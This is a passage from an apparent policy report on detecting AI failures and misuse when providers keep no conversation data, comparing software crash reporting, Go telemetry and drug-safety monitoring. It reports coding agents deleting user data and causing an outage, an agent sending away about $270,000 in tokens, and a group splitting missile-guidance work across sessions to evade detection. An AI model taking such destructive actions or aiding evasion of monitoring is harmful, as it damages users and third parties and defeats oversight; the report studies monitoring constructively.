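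Harm that builds up slowly is also difficult to detect because a check on each reply can miss it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, analyzed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children, including the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy in 2024 after a relationship of several months with a chatbot character on Character.AI. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Detecting the harm requires a review of the whole conversation history, or a parent, friend or teacher who knows the child.

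ZDR doesn't cover ordinary consumer chats, so it usually isn't the obstacle here. It can matter when another company builds a companion app on a provider's API. The app's developer may hold months of conversation, while the provider sees only the part that the app sends with each request. In that case, only the developer can follow a user over time, and it may be a small firm with no safety team.

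Sometimes the person harmed never used the AI system. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The girls in the photographs had not accepted any terms of service or chosen any privacy setting. The users made those choices, and they had every reason to want no record. The people whose political opinions were in the data the French-speaking activist stole had not used the AI system either. They may learn that someone took their data, but they cannot tell that an AI model helped, so their complaints would probably appear in statistics on data breaches and not in any count of AI incidents.

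### Do severe failures surface anyway?

Supporters of strong privacy terms can reply that the most serious failures become known without stored conversations, because victims complain, families sue and journalists investigate. If so, storing everyone's conversations would greatly reduce privacy and mostly add minor cases to the count.

There is good evidence that people can notice some AI failures without a transcript. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a system holding two and a half years of student work, and another that wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon's cloud division was using internally, deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage.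 Jiao and colleagues include a case at a school near Baltimore in which an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

In all these cases the damage was sudden and large, people could easily connect it to an AI system, and someone was free to talk about it. For failures like these, the counterargument mostly holds. ZDR may slightly delay the provider's discovery, but a customer whose files have vanished has a strong incentive to complain. The bigger problem is explaining what happened. The full details of the Amazon outage are still not public, even though everyone affected knew about it. A customer that keeps good logs can explain the failure without giving the provider a permanent copy.

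The counterargument fails for espionage, because victims of successful spying don't know it happened. Similarly, when Claude broke into organizations during Anthropic's tests, the first two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The counterargument is also weak when harm is spread thinly over many people. Each of the 25,000 people on the dating apps may have lost only a little money and some time, and a user who suspected the truth saw only her own matches.

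Reports from victims can't reveal misuse before it causes harm. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic says that the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to work out why. Such cases are probably the strongest argument for storing some kind of record, but they involve a very small share of users. Whether they justify keeping the conversations of a hospital or a law firm depends on how likely people like this group are to reach a model through those customers, and on whether other checks could stop them.

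For delayed harm, the answer depends on whether anyone still has the records by the time a victim discovers it.

The table below lists who is most likely to notice each type of failure and what difference ZDR makes. It assumes that any customer logs stay with the customer.

| Failure type | Likely observer | Effect of ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful single request | The provider's automatic checks | Small: the checks still run, but staff can't review what they flag |
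| Attack split over many requests or accounts | The provider's investigators; sometimes the victim | Large: metadata may link the accounts, but the text that shows their purpose is gone |
| Attack through a stolen key | The key's owner, from the bill; the provider | Large: a rise in use may show the theft, but not what the thief did |
| Deception that looks innocent in the conversation | Victims, journalists and outside investigators | Moderate: the first clue comes from outside, but nobody can confirm it or measure its extent from the provider's records |
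| Sudden, visible damage by an agent | The user or deployer | Small for discovery; large for explanation if the customer has no logs |
| Agent that enters an outsider's systems unnoticed | Whoever searches the agent's logs | Large, unless the customer searches its own |
| Plausible error | Often nobody; sometimes the user, later | Moderate: the provider can't recheck old answers, though many errors would pass a recheck |
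| Gradual dependence | Family and friends; the company that runs the app | None for ordinary consumer chats; large for the provider if an app uses its model under ZDR |
| Harm to someone outside the conversation | The injured person, who may not know that AI was involved | Varies: small if the harm is obvious and clearly due to AI, large if only the conversation shows the connection |

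## What software crash reporting learned

Software makers have collected failure reports from customers' computers since the 1990s, and many customers have always declined to send them. Microsoft's system, Windows Error Reporting (WER), started in 1999. Ten years later it ran on about a billion computers, and *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) described how it worked.

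### From a crash to a ranked list

Windows creates a report when it detects that a program has hit an error it can't handle, an installation has failed, or a program has gone five seconds without responding to the user. If Windows itself crashes, it finds the evidence on the disk when it restarts. The user doesn't have to notice or describe anything.

The computer then builds a short label from the name and version of the program, the component that failed, and the position in the code where it failed. Two computers that hit the same bug should produce the same label. Microsoft uses the term "bucket" for a group of reports that probably share a cause.

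A dialog box then asks the user for consent to send the report, and the default answer is no. Users can also choose to always or never send reports. In a company, an administrator can turn reporting off, force it on for everyone, or direct the reports to the company's own server and pass on only some of them.

If the user agrees, the computer first sends only the label. More than 90% of reports end there, because Microsoft already has enough data on that bug. Otherwise the server requests more, usually a minidump, a small extract from the computer's memory at the moment of failure. By default, WER tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. If a fix already exists, the user gets a link to it.

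Programmers start with the buckets that have the most reports. This works well because a few bugs cause a large share of the problems. In an internal trial of Office 2010, the most common bugs accounted for a quarter of all reports but well under 1% of the buckets, while the rarest quarter of the reports was spread over about 90% of the buckets. Microsoft's programmers were also 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported through WER than one reported by a person, because people describe symptoms, while the automatic reports show what was happening inside the program.

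The ranking counts reports rather than people, and the difference is occasionally large. In February 2007, malware called Renos made part of Windows crash and restart endlessly. Reports climbed to almost 1.2 million a day from a fairly small number of computers, one of which sent 27,000.

### The reports that never arrived

Microsoft instrumented more than 100,000 computers to measure how many error reports went unsent. Glerum and colleagues estimate that users submitted 40% to 50% of error reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on its successor, Vista. Vista let people agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the opt-in rate.

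That change made the totals harder to interpret. Between January 2003 and January 2009, the number of reports grew by a factor of 30, while the number of computers connecting to Microsoft's update service grew by a factor of 13. The average number of reports per computer therefore rose by a factor of about 2.3, although the number of errors per user was falling. Vista users were more likely to send reports, and Vista reported kinds of failure that XP had ignored. So the number of reports can rise while the software improves, as in the invented example of the coding agents whose reports doubled.

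Glerum and colleagues don't compare errors on computers that sent reports with errors on computers that didn't. They reasoned that they needed only "a statistically significant sample" of errors, but, as with the vaccination surveys, a huge sample can still underrepresent a particular kind of user.

Uneven reporting may not matter much for fixing bugs, because it usually delays the fix for a common bug without preventing it. Suppose one bug causes 10,000 crashes on home computers, where people send 75% of reports, and another causes 20,000 crashes in offices, where many administrators have switched reporting off and only 20% of reports are sent. Microsoft receives 7,500 reports of the first bug and 4,000 of the second, so it fixes the first one first, even though the second causes twice as many crashes. The second bug then moves up the list, and its fix reaches every office, including those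 that never sent a report. Uneven reporting can prevent a fix when a bug occurs only on computers that send no reports, such as a fault in software that a single bank wrote for itself.

WER data did show one difference between groups of users. Some enthusiasts "over-clock" their processors, running them faster than the manufacturer intended, which can cause crashes. Over-clocked machines produced nearly 5% of the crash reports during the beta test of an XP update but only about 1% after its general release. Glerum and colleagues saw the same pattern in later tests. Both figures come from people who sent reports, so they compare volunteer testers with ordinary users, not senders with non-senders. Software makers need to adjust for such differences when they predict a product's quality from a beta test. For this reason, *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions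 of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) examined crashes and usage among millions of Windows users.

### Random samples of ordinary use

A crash report describes only the failure, so engineers can't easily tell which of the program's earlier steps were unusual. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) proposed recording a little of every run, including successful ones.

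The tool inserts thousands of small checks into a program, such as whether a function returned zero or whether one number is larger than another. Each time the program reaches a check, it has a small chance, typically 1 in 1,000, of recording the result. At the end of the run, the program sends a list of counts and reports whether it crashed. The choice of which checks to record has to be random, because if the program recorded every hundredth check and a loop contained two of them, it would always record the same one.

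Liblit and colleagues tried this on ccrypt, an encryption program with a known bug. It crashed if it asked whether to overwrite a file and the user ended the input without answering. The researchers kept 1,710 counters over 2,990 runs, 88 of which crashed. They then discarded every condition that the program had never recorded or had recorded during a successful run. The two that remained were that the output file already existed and that the program had received no answer to its question. The second caused the bug. No single run could have shown this, because each recorded only a tiny part of what happened.

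The second test used the calculator program bc, which crashed on about a quarter of random inputs. It was harder because the underlying mistake didn't cause a crash every time, so the researchers couldn't simply eliminate conditions. They fitted a statistical model to 30,150 counters from 4,390 runs to find the conditions that best predicted a crash. The top five all pointed to the same line out of 8,910, which contained a previously unknown copying mistake that had been there since at least 1992. Recording at a rate of 1 in 1,000 slowed bc by only 0.5%.

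A low sampling rate is likely to catch a rare failure only if the software is used a lot. The earlier formula for the chance of seeing a failure at least once, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, still applies, but r is now the event's frequency multiplied by the sampling rate.

Liblit and colleagues calculate that if an event occurs in one run in 100 and the sampling rate is 1 in 1,000, it takes 230,258 runs to have a 90% chance of recording the event at least once. Microsoft sold 60 million licenses for Office XP in the product's first year. If each licensee opened Word twice a week, they would produce that many runs every 19 minutes.

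The table applies the formula to a smaller program with a million runs and the same sampling rate.

| Bug occurs once in | Occurrences | Expected recordings | Chance of at least one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 runs | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 runs | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

In 100,000 runs, a program that randomly keeps 1 in 1,000 results will almost certainly record the most common bug. It probably won't record the rarest, which occurs once in 10,000 runs, even though that bug strikes about ten times. With 100 million runs, the program would record the rarest bug about ten times. More use solves this problem because the program drops results regardless of what they were, so the dropped records are missing completely at random.

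People don't decide at random whether to take part, and sampling can't correct for that. Liblit and colleagues generated their runs with scripts instead of collecting them from real users, so their experiments don't test this. They argue that sampling should make people more willing to join, since one run reveals very little about anyone. They also accept that engineers can fix only "bugs about which the customer is willing to provide useful information".

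### The argument over Go

In February 2023 Russ Cox, the Google engineer who then led development of the programming language Go, proposed to combine random sampling with collection by default. The programs that compile and check Go code would keep counts on the user's computer of events such as crashes and the use of particular features. Each week a small random sample of computers would upload their counts, unless their owners had opted out. The counts would contain none of the user's code, and anyone could inspect the results.

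Cox's case for collection by default rested on sample size. *Go Telemetry*, the Go team's guide to the system, puts the number of participants needed at about 16,000. With a random sample of that size, an estimate such as "30% of users have Windows" will be within about one percentage point of the truth 99% of the time. The number needed hardly changes as the population grows, so a popular product can collect less data from each user. If there were two million installations, each would have a 0.8% chance of being chosen in a given week and would upload data about once every two and a half years. Under opt-in, the same 16,000 volunteers have to upload every week. Collection by default would therefore have taken much less data from each person, but without their agreement.

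Many Go developers objected to the telemetry proposal. Some didn't trust Google and wanted telemetry to be opt-in, according to the news article *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*. The Go team at first rejected opt-in because it expected so few people to join that the data would be of little value. In *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, the public discussion of the proposal, one developer wrote that trust in Google's behavior was "at an all time low". Another asked what would happen if somebody flooded the system with false data.

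A developer called Stephen raised an objection on the project's mailing list, in the thread *Go and telemetry* (2023). He builds his program constantly on one type of computer, while the people who download his code build it on other types three or four times a year. Telemetry would be much more likely to record his builds than theirs, so the Go team might conclude that hardly anyone uses the other types. This would be a problem even if nobody opted out. It is another version of the missing "mile" for coding agents, since counting builds and counting users can give quite different answers.

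Cox changed the design. The version the project accepted in April 2023 still counts events on the user's computer by default, but uploads nothing without explicit consent.

The first program with the new system was gopls, which gives code editors features such as autocompletion for Go. After its release in October 2023, about 100 people turned on uploading, according to the Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024). Almost none of them used Windows. The team then began prompting some VS Code users to turn it on. By September 2024, the prompt had reached 5% of Go programmers, and about 1,800 people were sending data each week, about a ninth of the target. VS Code users were now overrepresented. In June, hyangah (2024) had asked in *x/tools/gopls* for the prompt to appear in every editor that uses gopls, but the task was still open the following February.

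Gopls selects users at random for the request. Its source code (Go Authors, 2023) gives each user a random number from 1 to 1,000, and only users with 10 or less can be asked. This is fairer than relying on blog readers, but the people who say yes are still volunteers. The figure of 16,000 assumes a random sample, and the Go team warns in its guide that volunteers may be more experienced than other Go developers and that the imbalance grows over time. Recruiting 16,000 volunteers would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this imbalance.

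Even so, data from the 1,800 volunteers was very useful for finding bugs. The programmers had put checks into gopls for conditions they believed could never occur, and the telemetry showed that many did. Some of these bugs were invisible to users, but many caused misbehavior, such as missing cross-references or slightly wrong completions. The Go Blog says these might mildly annoy a user who "probably wouldn't bother to report" them. Even a small, unrepresentative group can therefore reveal failures that nobody complains about. The system is still running, and the Go team published charts for the week of November 5 to 11, 2026.

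Microsoft (2025) announced that its own build of Go would use the opposite default, collecting telemetry from version 1.25 onward unless the user opts out.

### Sharers compared with everyone else

Mozilla asked users of test versions of its Firefox browser to share performance telemetry, and fewer than 3% agreed. But nearly every copy of Firefox also sent a separate message that included how long the browser took to start. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) used these messages to compare the volunteers' start-up times with those of almost all users, and found no significant difference.

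This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. Mozilla had about 1.9 billion records but ran its main test on random samples of about 20,000 and averaged the results. The volunteers' start-up times were about 2% shorter, but the margin of error ran from roughly 10% shorter to 6% longer, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. A second test used all the data but grouped it in a way that, as Mozilla acknowledged, made differences harder to detect. Start-up time is also only one measure, and volunteers with typical start-up times could still have crashes more often or use different features.

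Mozilla's later advice to its analysts is much more pessimistic. *Analysis Gotchas* warns that selection bias makes data from people who tick the box for extra collection in the ordinary version of Firefox "useless for analysis". It gives no figures, and it recommends asking people to install the beta version instead, which sends the extra data automatically. Beta users are also volunteers. When Mozilla surveyed Firefox 4 beta users to find out which kinds of people were missing, it received more than 30,000 replies, from about 7% of them.

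The guide also shows how much heavy users can affect a result. In one beta version, copies of Firefox set as the default browser sent 63% of the data messages but made up only about 46% of installations. If an AI provider reports a share of conversations, that figure could differ just as much from the share of customers.

Firefox crash rates had a selection problem unrelated to privacy. Firefox installs an update when it restarts, and a crash forces a restart. *Better or worse* (2017) points out that people whose browsers crash often therefore tend to get a new version first, so the version can look unstable in its first days even if it is no worse than the old one. A new AI model might have the same problem if customers with the hardest tasks switch to it first.

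It can also be hard to tell which kind of bias is present. When two of Mozilla's dashboards conflicted on whether the beta or the release version crashed more, a commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker listed several possible causes. Release users might send crash reports more often or leave the browser open longer, or the dashboards might cover different versions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

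Windows can detect a crash without any information about what the user was trying to do. But when the bank's coding agent deletes the wrong files, every command succeeds and the operating system has no error to report. The experience with gopls suggests a partial solution, in which programmers define in advance some things an agent should never do and count how often it does them. For example, a check could record each deletion outside the agent's assigned folder. Checking folder names alone would miss deletions made through pointers, which is how the agent that deleted 48,218 live files reached them. It's hard to write such a check for a plausible but incorrect contract summary, because the software would need the right answer to compare it with.

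Language model failures are also much harder to group than crashes. A crash happens at a particular place in the code, so the same bug usually produces the same label. Even so, Glerum and colleagues estimate that WER may have put as many as 37% of the PowerPoint reports from the Office trial in the wrong bucket. A language model can make the same mistake in different words for every customer, and may not repeat it when an engineer tries the same prompt again. A classifier can assign a category such as "unauthorized deletion", but that category would cover many unrelated causes.

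WER can collect so little because its labels show when a bug is already familiar, which lets Microsoft skip the minidump more than nine times in ten. An AI provider without reliable labels would have to examine customers' text much more often. That text is more sensitive than most crash data. Go's crash records contain only the names and line numbers of functions in Go's own tools. Minidumps can include fragments of what the user was working on, so Microsoft limits both what they contain and what its staff may use them for. A conversation with an AI system consists almost entirely of such material. Someone who is happy to send a crash label may refuse to send a conversation, so AI companies that ask for conversations should probably expect less than the 40% to 80% that Microsoft achieved.

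Crash reporting offers very little guidance on deliberate misuse. Microsoft has used Windows Error Reporting to discover attacks on Windows flaws it hadn't known about, because attacks can crash the victim's computer. The victim decides whether to send the report and has good reason to. When someone uses an AI model to plan a fraud, the record is the attacker's own conversation, and the attacker chooses the privacy settings.

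Counting failures first and asking for details later is the practice that transfers best, and coding agents are the most promising place to try it. The bank's agent could send a short label with the model's version and the type of rule it broke. If the provider had already seen 500 similar cases, it would need nothing more. If the label was new, the provider could ask the bank for the list of commands, and would still know about the failure if the bank refused.

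## What drug-safety monitoring learned

Windows can detect a crash automatically, but a drug's side effect usually goes unrecorded until someone suspects the drug. US law has required drug companies to report adverse reactions since 1962, so researchers have had decades to measure what these reports miss.

Companies test drugs on volunteers before they sell them, but the trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in that trial, but it would harm about 100 of the first million people to take the drug.

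Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Nearly one in three drugs* (2017) describes a study of 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Nearly a third later had a significant safety problem. The researchers counted three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications, so some drugs must have had more than one of these actions.

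Regulators look for these problems largely in spontaneous reports, which a doctor, pharmacist or patient chooses to submit after noticing a suspected harm. In the US, anyone can report to the FDA directly or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. The reports go into the FAERS database, which the FDA is now merging into a platform it launched in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026).

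### How many side effects go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had such a count, usually from an intensive search for side effects in a hospital or general practice. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never reached the reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

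Newer work hasn't produced a more precise figure. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*, compared the number of reports in FAERS with the number they expected from each drug's use and its known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ran from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the reaction. For biological drugs it ran from 0.002% to more than 100%. (More than 100% is possible because people report suspicions, some of them wrong, and because the expected number is itself an estimate.)

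The wide range in reporting rates is a bigger problem than the low average, because the FDA can't reliably compare drugs when one reaction is thousands of times more likely than another to be reported.

Severity explains some of the variation. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir could compare, the median share reported was 5% for all reactions and 20% for the more serious ones. But in the hospital studies, it was 5% even for serious reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) matched UK hospital records with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the British equivalent of FAERS. It also found less under-reporting of fatal reactions, although the figures varied widely between the 20 types of reaction studied.

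Even dramatic drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes off in sheets. The study found 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4% had reached the national monitoring program. Reporting was much higher at one Australian center, where a study found that doctors had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. The Canadian result somewhat weakens the argument that the worst AI failures will become known anyway, because nearly all the cases were missing from the national program even though the patients and their doctors knew something terrible had happened.

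The mix of reports also depends on whether someone asks for them. In Japan, drug companies' representatives regularly visit hospitals during a new drug's first six months on the market and ask about side effects. In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) studied 5,967 reactions to five drugs made by their employer. After the six months of visits, the proportion of reported reactions that were serious rose for all five drugs. Matsuda and colleagues think this was probably because doctors report serious reactions more readily than minor ones, although they couldn't rule out that the reactions had really become more serious.

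New rules can push the mix in the opposite direction. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth of the EU's database after legal changes in 2012 seems to have come mainly from non-serious reactions reported by patients and other members of the public. An AI provider that adds a "report a problem" button should expect a similar increase in users' reports of minor problems.

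### Novelty and publicity

Doctors may report a reaction more readily when it is new to them. Drug-safety specialists long expected reports to peak one to two years after a drug's launch and then decline, a pattern known as the Weber effect. This pattern may no longer hold in the US, where an analysis of 62 drugs found little sign of it in FAERS, according to Reactions Weekly's *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014).

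The evidence on publicity is more striking but conflicting. Some statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. In *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008) compared the number of reports to the FDA with an estimate of how many US patients had been hospitalized with the condition. For the statin cerivastatin, the share of cases reported rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after a letter warned doctors about the danger. At those rates, reports would more than double even if the number of cases stayed the same.

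For atorvastatin, a rival drug, the share was 5.0%, compared with 31.2% for cerivastatin over the whole period. Anyone who divided the number of reports by the number of users would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two drugs about sixfold. (Cerivastatin really was more dangerous, but nobody could have learned how much more from those reports.)

Publicity can also change what people experience. In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Before any news coverage, the national monitoring center received about six reports a month. During four months when television news covered patients' complaints, it received about 79 a month, and reports of suicidal thoughts rose from 0.4 a month to 24. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill,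 Gamble and Petrie, 2020) attributes these increases to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects become anxious, watch for symptoms and blame the drug for them. If this is right, the stories affected patients' symptoms as well as their willingness to report them.

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) argue in *Stimulated Reporting* that publicity usually matters much less. For 43 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert, they compared the number of reports in the six months before and after the alert. As a control, they made the same comparison for a "sham alert", a date 15 months earlier on which nothing had happened. Reports increased after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least half after seven of each.

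This comparison is a useful check on a field that tends to study its most dramatic cases, but it could hide an increase in the chance that a given harm is reported. The sham date always falls earlier in a drug's life, when its sales may be growing faster, and a real alert may persuade doctors to stop prescribing the drug. Four of the five researchers also worked for a company that analyzed FAERS data. The researchers did find clear jumps for a few drugs, so regulators have reason to check for a publicity effect in each case rather than assume one.

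### A ratio that needs no count of users

The FDA usually can't calculate the rate of a reaction from reports, because it doesn't know how many cases went unreported or exactly how many people took the drug. Analysts often check instead whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports compared with other drugs' reports. The ratio of the two shares is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR.

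Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one drug, and 20 of them mention a certain reaction. Of the 10,000 reports about all other drugs, 100 mention the same reaction.

| | Reports of the reaction | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

PRR = (20 / 200) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The reaction makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of the other reports, so the PRR is 10. A common rule flags a drug and reaction pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square value, from a test of whether chance could explain the gap, is at least 4. Here the chi-square value is about 129.

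*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the method on the Yellow Card database and flagged 481 drug-reaction combinations from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation, which is a manageable number. The large share of known side effects suggests the method was detecting real ones. The EMA, the EU's drug regulator, built the same ratio into the analysis system for its own database.

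The calculation works without a count of users because that number cancels out, and it can also work despite a great deal of under-reporting. If twice as many people take the drug, the 20 reports become 40 and the 200 become 400, so the ratio stays at 10%. It also stays at 10% if doctors are half as likely to report anything about this drug. If they are half as likely to report this reaction, whichever drug caused it, the counts become 10 of 190 and 50 of 9,950, and the PRR rises only from 10 to 10.5.

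However, the PRR is a poor measure of how dangerous a drug is. Two drugs could each have a million users and 20 reports of liver failure. One is otherwise easy to tolerate and has 200 reports in total, while the other makes many people nauseous and has 2,000. If liver failure makes up 1% of reports about other drugs, the first drug has a PRR of 10 and the second a PRR of 1, although their risk of liver failure may be the same. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that many published studies treat such ratios as risks.

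The method also fails when the chance of a report depends on the combination of drug and reaction, as it does after a warning letter about one side effect of one drug. If such a letter increased reporting as much as the cerivastatin letter did, the 20 reports would become about 47 and the total about 227. The PRR would rise from 10 to 21 even though no more patients had been harmed.

A rush of reports about one drug can hide a problem with another. Suppose lawyers preparing a lawsuit over a rival product submit 900 reports of the same reaction. The other drugs then have 1,000 such reports out of 10,900, or about 9%, and the PRR of the drug of interest falls from 10 to 1.1. Lawyers submitted a substantial proportion of the cases in *Identifying High-Risk Medications for Drug-Induced Dystonia*, a study of drugs that cause involuntary muscle contractions.

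Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to read the reports. The public version of FAERS contains coded fields such as the drug and the reaction, but omits the written descriptions to protect patients' privacy. Outside researchers may have to file a freedom-of-information request to see them. AI companies face much the same problem. They can calculate the ratio from a few coded fields, but somebody usually has to read the conversation to find out whether the suspicion is right.

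### Models in place of drugs

An analyst would apply the method to AI by replacing the drug with a model and the reaction with a type of failure. This is attractive to people outside the companies because they rarely know how much people use each model. Suppose a database has 1,000 failure reports about a new model, including 100 unauthorized deletions, and 10,000 reports about other models, including 200 deletions. The PRR is 5. The table shows how different opt-outs would affect it.

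| Who is missing | Deletions among the new model's reports | Deletions among other models' reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Half of the new model's customers | 50 of 500 | 200 of 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Half of all deletions, whatever the model | 50 of 950 | 100 of 9,900 | 5.2 |
| 90% of the new model's deletions | 10 of 910 | 200 of 10,000 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the new model looks only about half as prone to deletions as the others. This could easily happen if banks chose the new model for their coding agents and ran it under zero data retention (ZDR), while hobbyists did similar work with older models and shared their data. The new model's remaining reports would then come mostly from people who use it as a chatbot, which has no files to delete.

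An analyst could check for this problem by calculating the ratio separately for coding agents and chatbots, or for businesses and consumers. This helps only if the reports record which group each case belongs to and some banks still share data.

Existing collections of AI incidents are also small for this purpose. Cutroneo and colleagues use 500 reports as the lower limit for a small drug database, while Kumar and colleagues' registry for AI agents has 487 records. Once an analyst divides those by model and type of failure, most cells will contain one case or none.

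### Searching records without collecting them

A regulator can also search medical records for signs of harm. The FDA does this through Sentinel, which it developed after Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring better monitoring of drugs on the market. Health insurers and other health-care organizations keep their patients' records on their own computers but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating center sends every organization the same program. Each organization runs it on its records, checks the output and returns a summary.

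Suppose the FDA wants to know how often patients are hospitalized for liver failure within 90 days of starting a new drug, compared with a similar older one. Three organizations might return these invented figures:

| Organization | Started the new drug | Liver failures | Started the older drug | Liver failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 3 |
| B | 100,000 | 15 | 90,000 | 4 |
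| C | 60,000 | 7 | 70,000 | 3 |
| Total | 200,000 | 30 | 200,000 | 10 |

The rate is 1.5 per 10,000 for the new drug and 0.5 for the old one. No doctor had to suspect a drug, and no individual patient's record left the organization that held it. The FDA has the number of users as well as the number of cases, so these are real rates. They could still be misleading if doctors gave the new drug to sicker patients, so analysts try to compare patients with similar medical histories.

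Sentinel largely avoids the consent bias that affected the hospital studies described earlier, because it doesn't ask each patient for permission. People who worry about leaks or about strangers reading their files may accept this, since the records stay where they were, but people who object to any use of their records beyond their own treatment have good reason to object to Sentinel too.

The system still can't find a harm that never led to a medical visit or that a doctor recorded under the wrong code, and it covers only patients of the participating organizations. Most of its searches also start from a question somebody has thought to ask, so spontaneous reports remain useful for suggesting what to look for.

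### What the records showed about Vioxx

Volunteered reports are badly suited to measuring harms like the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Many users were older people with arthritis, and heart attacks are common among older people. Suppose 100,000 patients took such a drug for a year, 1,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug caused another 500. A doctor who saw one of those 1,500 heart attacks would have little reason to blame a painkiller, and no examination could distinguish the extra 500 from the rest. But anyone with complete records for those patients and for 100,000 similar patients who didn't take the drug could see 1,500 heart attacks in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

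David Graham, an FDA scientist, led a study of this kind, published in *The Lancet* in 2005. His team used the records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its patients, and found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease. The odds of such disease were 59% higher for patients on rofecoxib than for those on celecoxib, a similar painkiller. At high doses of rofecoxib, they were about 3.6 times as high, although that figure is based on few cases and has a wide margin of error.

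Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. The records alone hadn't settled the matter. Sentinel didn't exist yet, and Vioxx was one reason Congress wanted a system like it.

With records that cover a known population, researchers can also measure a risk that doctors already suspect. Graham, Staffa and colleagues (2004), in *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs*, used insurance claims from 11 US health plans to follow people who started taking statins or fibrates, another type of cholesterol drug. They found 24 patients with rhabdomyolysis, according to Relias Media's *Statins, Rhabdomyolysis, and the FDA*. Cerivastatin taken alone carried about ten times the risk. Among patients who took it with the fibrate gemfibrozil, there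 was about one case a year for every 10 to 13 people treated. Even with so few cases, that is an extraordinarily high risk, and a PRR could not have shown how high it was.

The closest AI equivalent of the Vioxx problem is a model that makes a common mistake slightly more common. If an old model left an important clause out of 2% of contract summaries and its replacement did so in 3%, hardly any lawyers would notice. Someone would have to check many summaries from both models to detect the difference. Under ZDR the provider can't do that afterwards, but each law firm could run the same check on its own files and send back two numbers.

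### How much of this carries over to AI

Drugs are much easier to track than models. A pill contains the same chemical this year as last year, and a prescription records who received it, when and at what dose. A provider may replace a model within months. Two companies that use the same version may also give it different instructions and tools, so only one company's agent may be able to delete files. A useful report would have to include the version, the tools and the permissions. Even then, a year-long investigation might finish after most customers had moved to another model, although the successor might well have the same fault.

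Medicine also has standard codes for illnesses and reactions, developed over decades and still debated. Matsuda and colleagues needed five reviewers to classify the reactions to five drugs. AI failures have no codes that everyone uses. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a more modest starting point, adapted from a method for framing medical questions. An analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For the bank, the question might be how many deletions outside the assigned folder occur per quarter among businesses that let coding agents edit files. Several companies could then count the same thing, even without universal codes.

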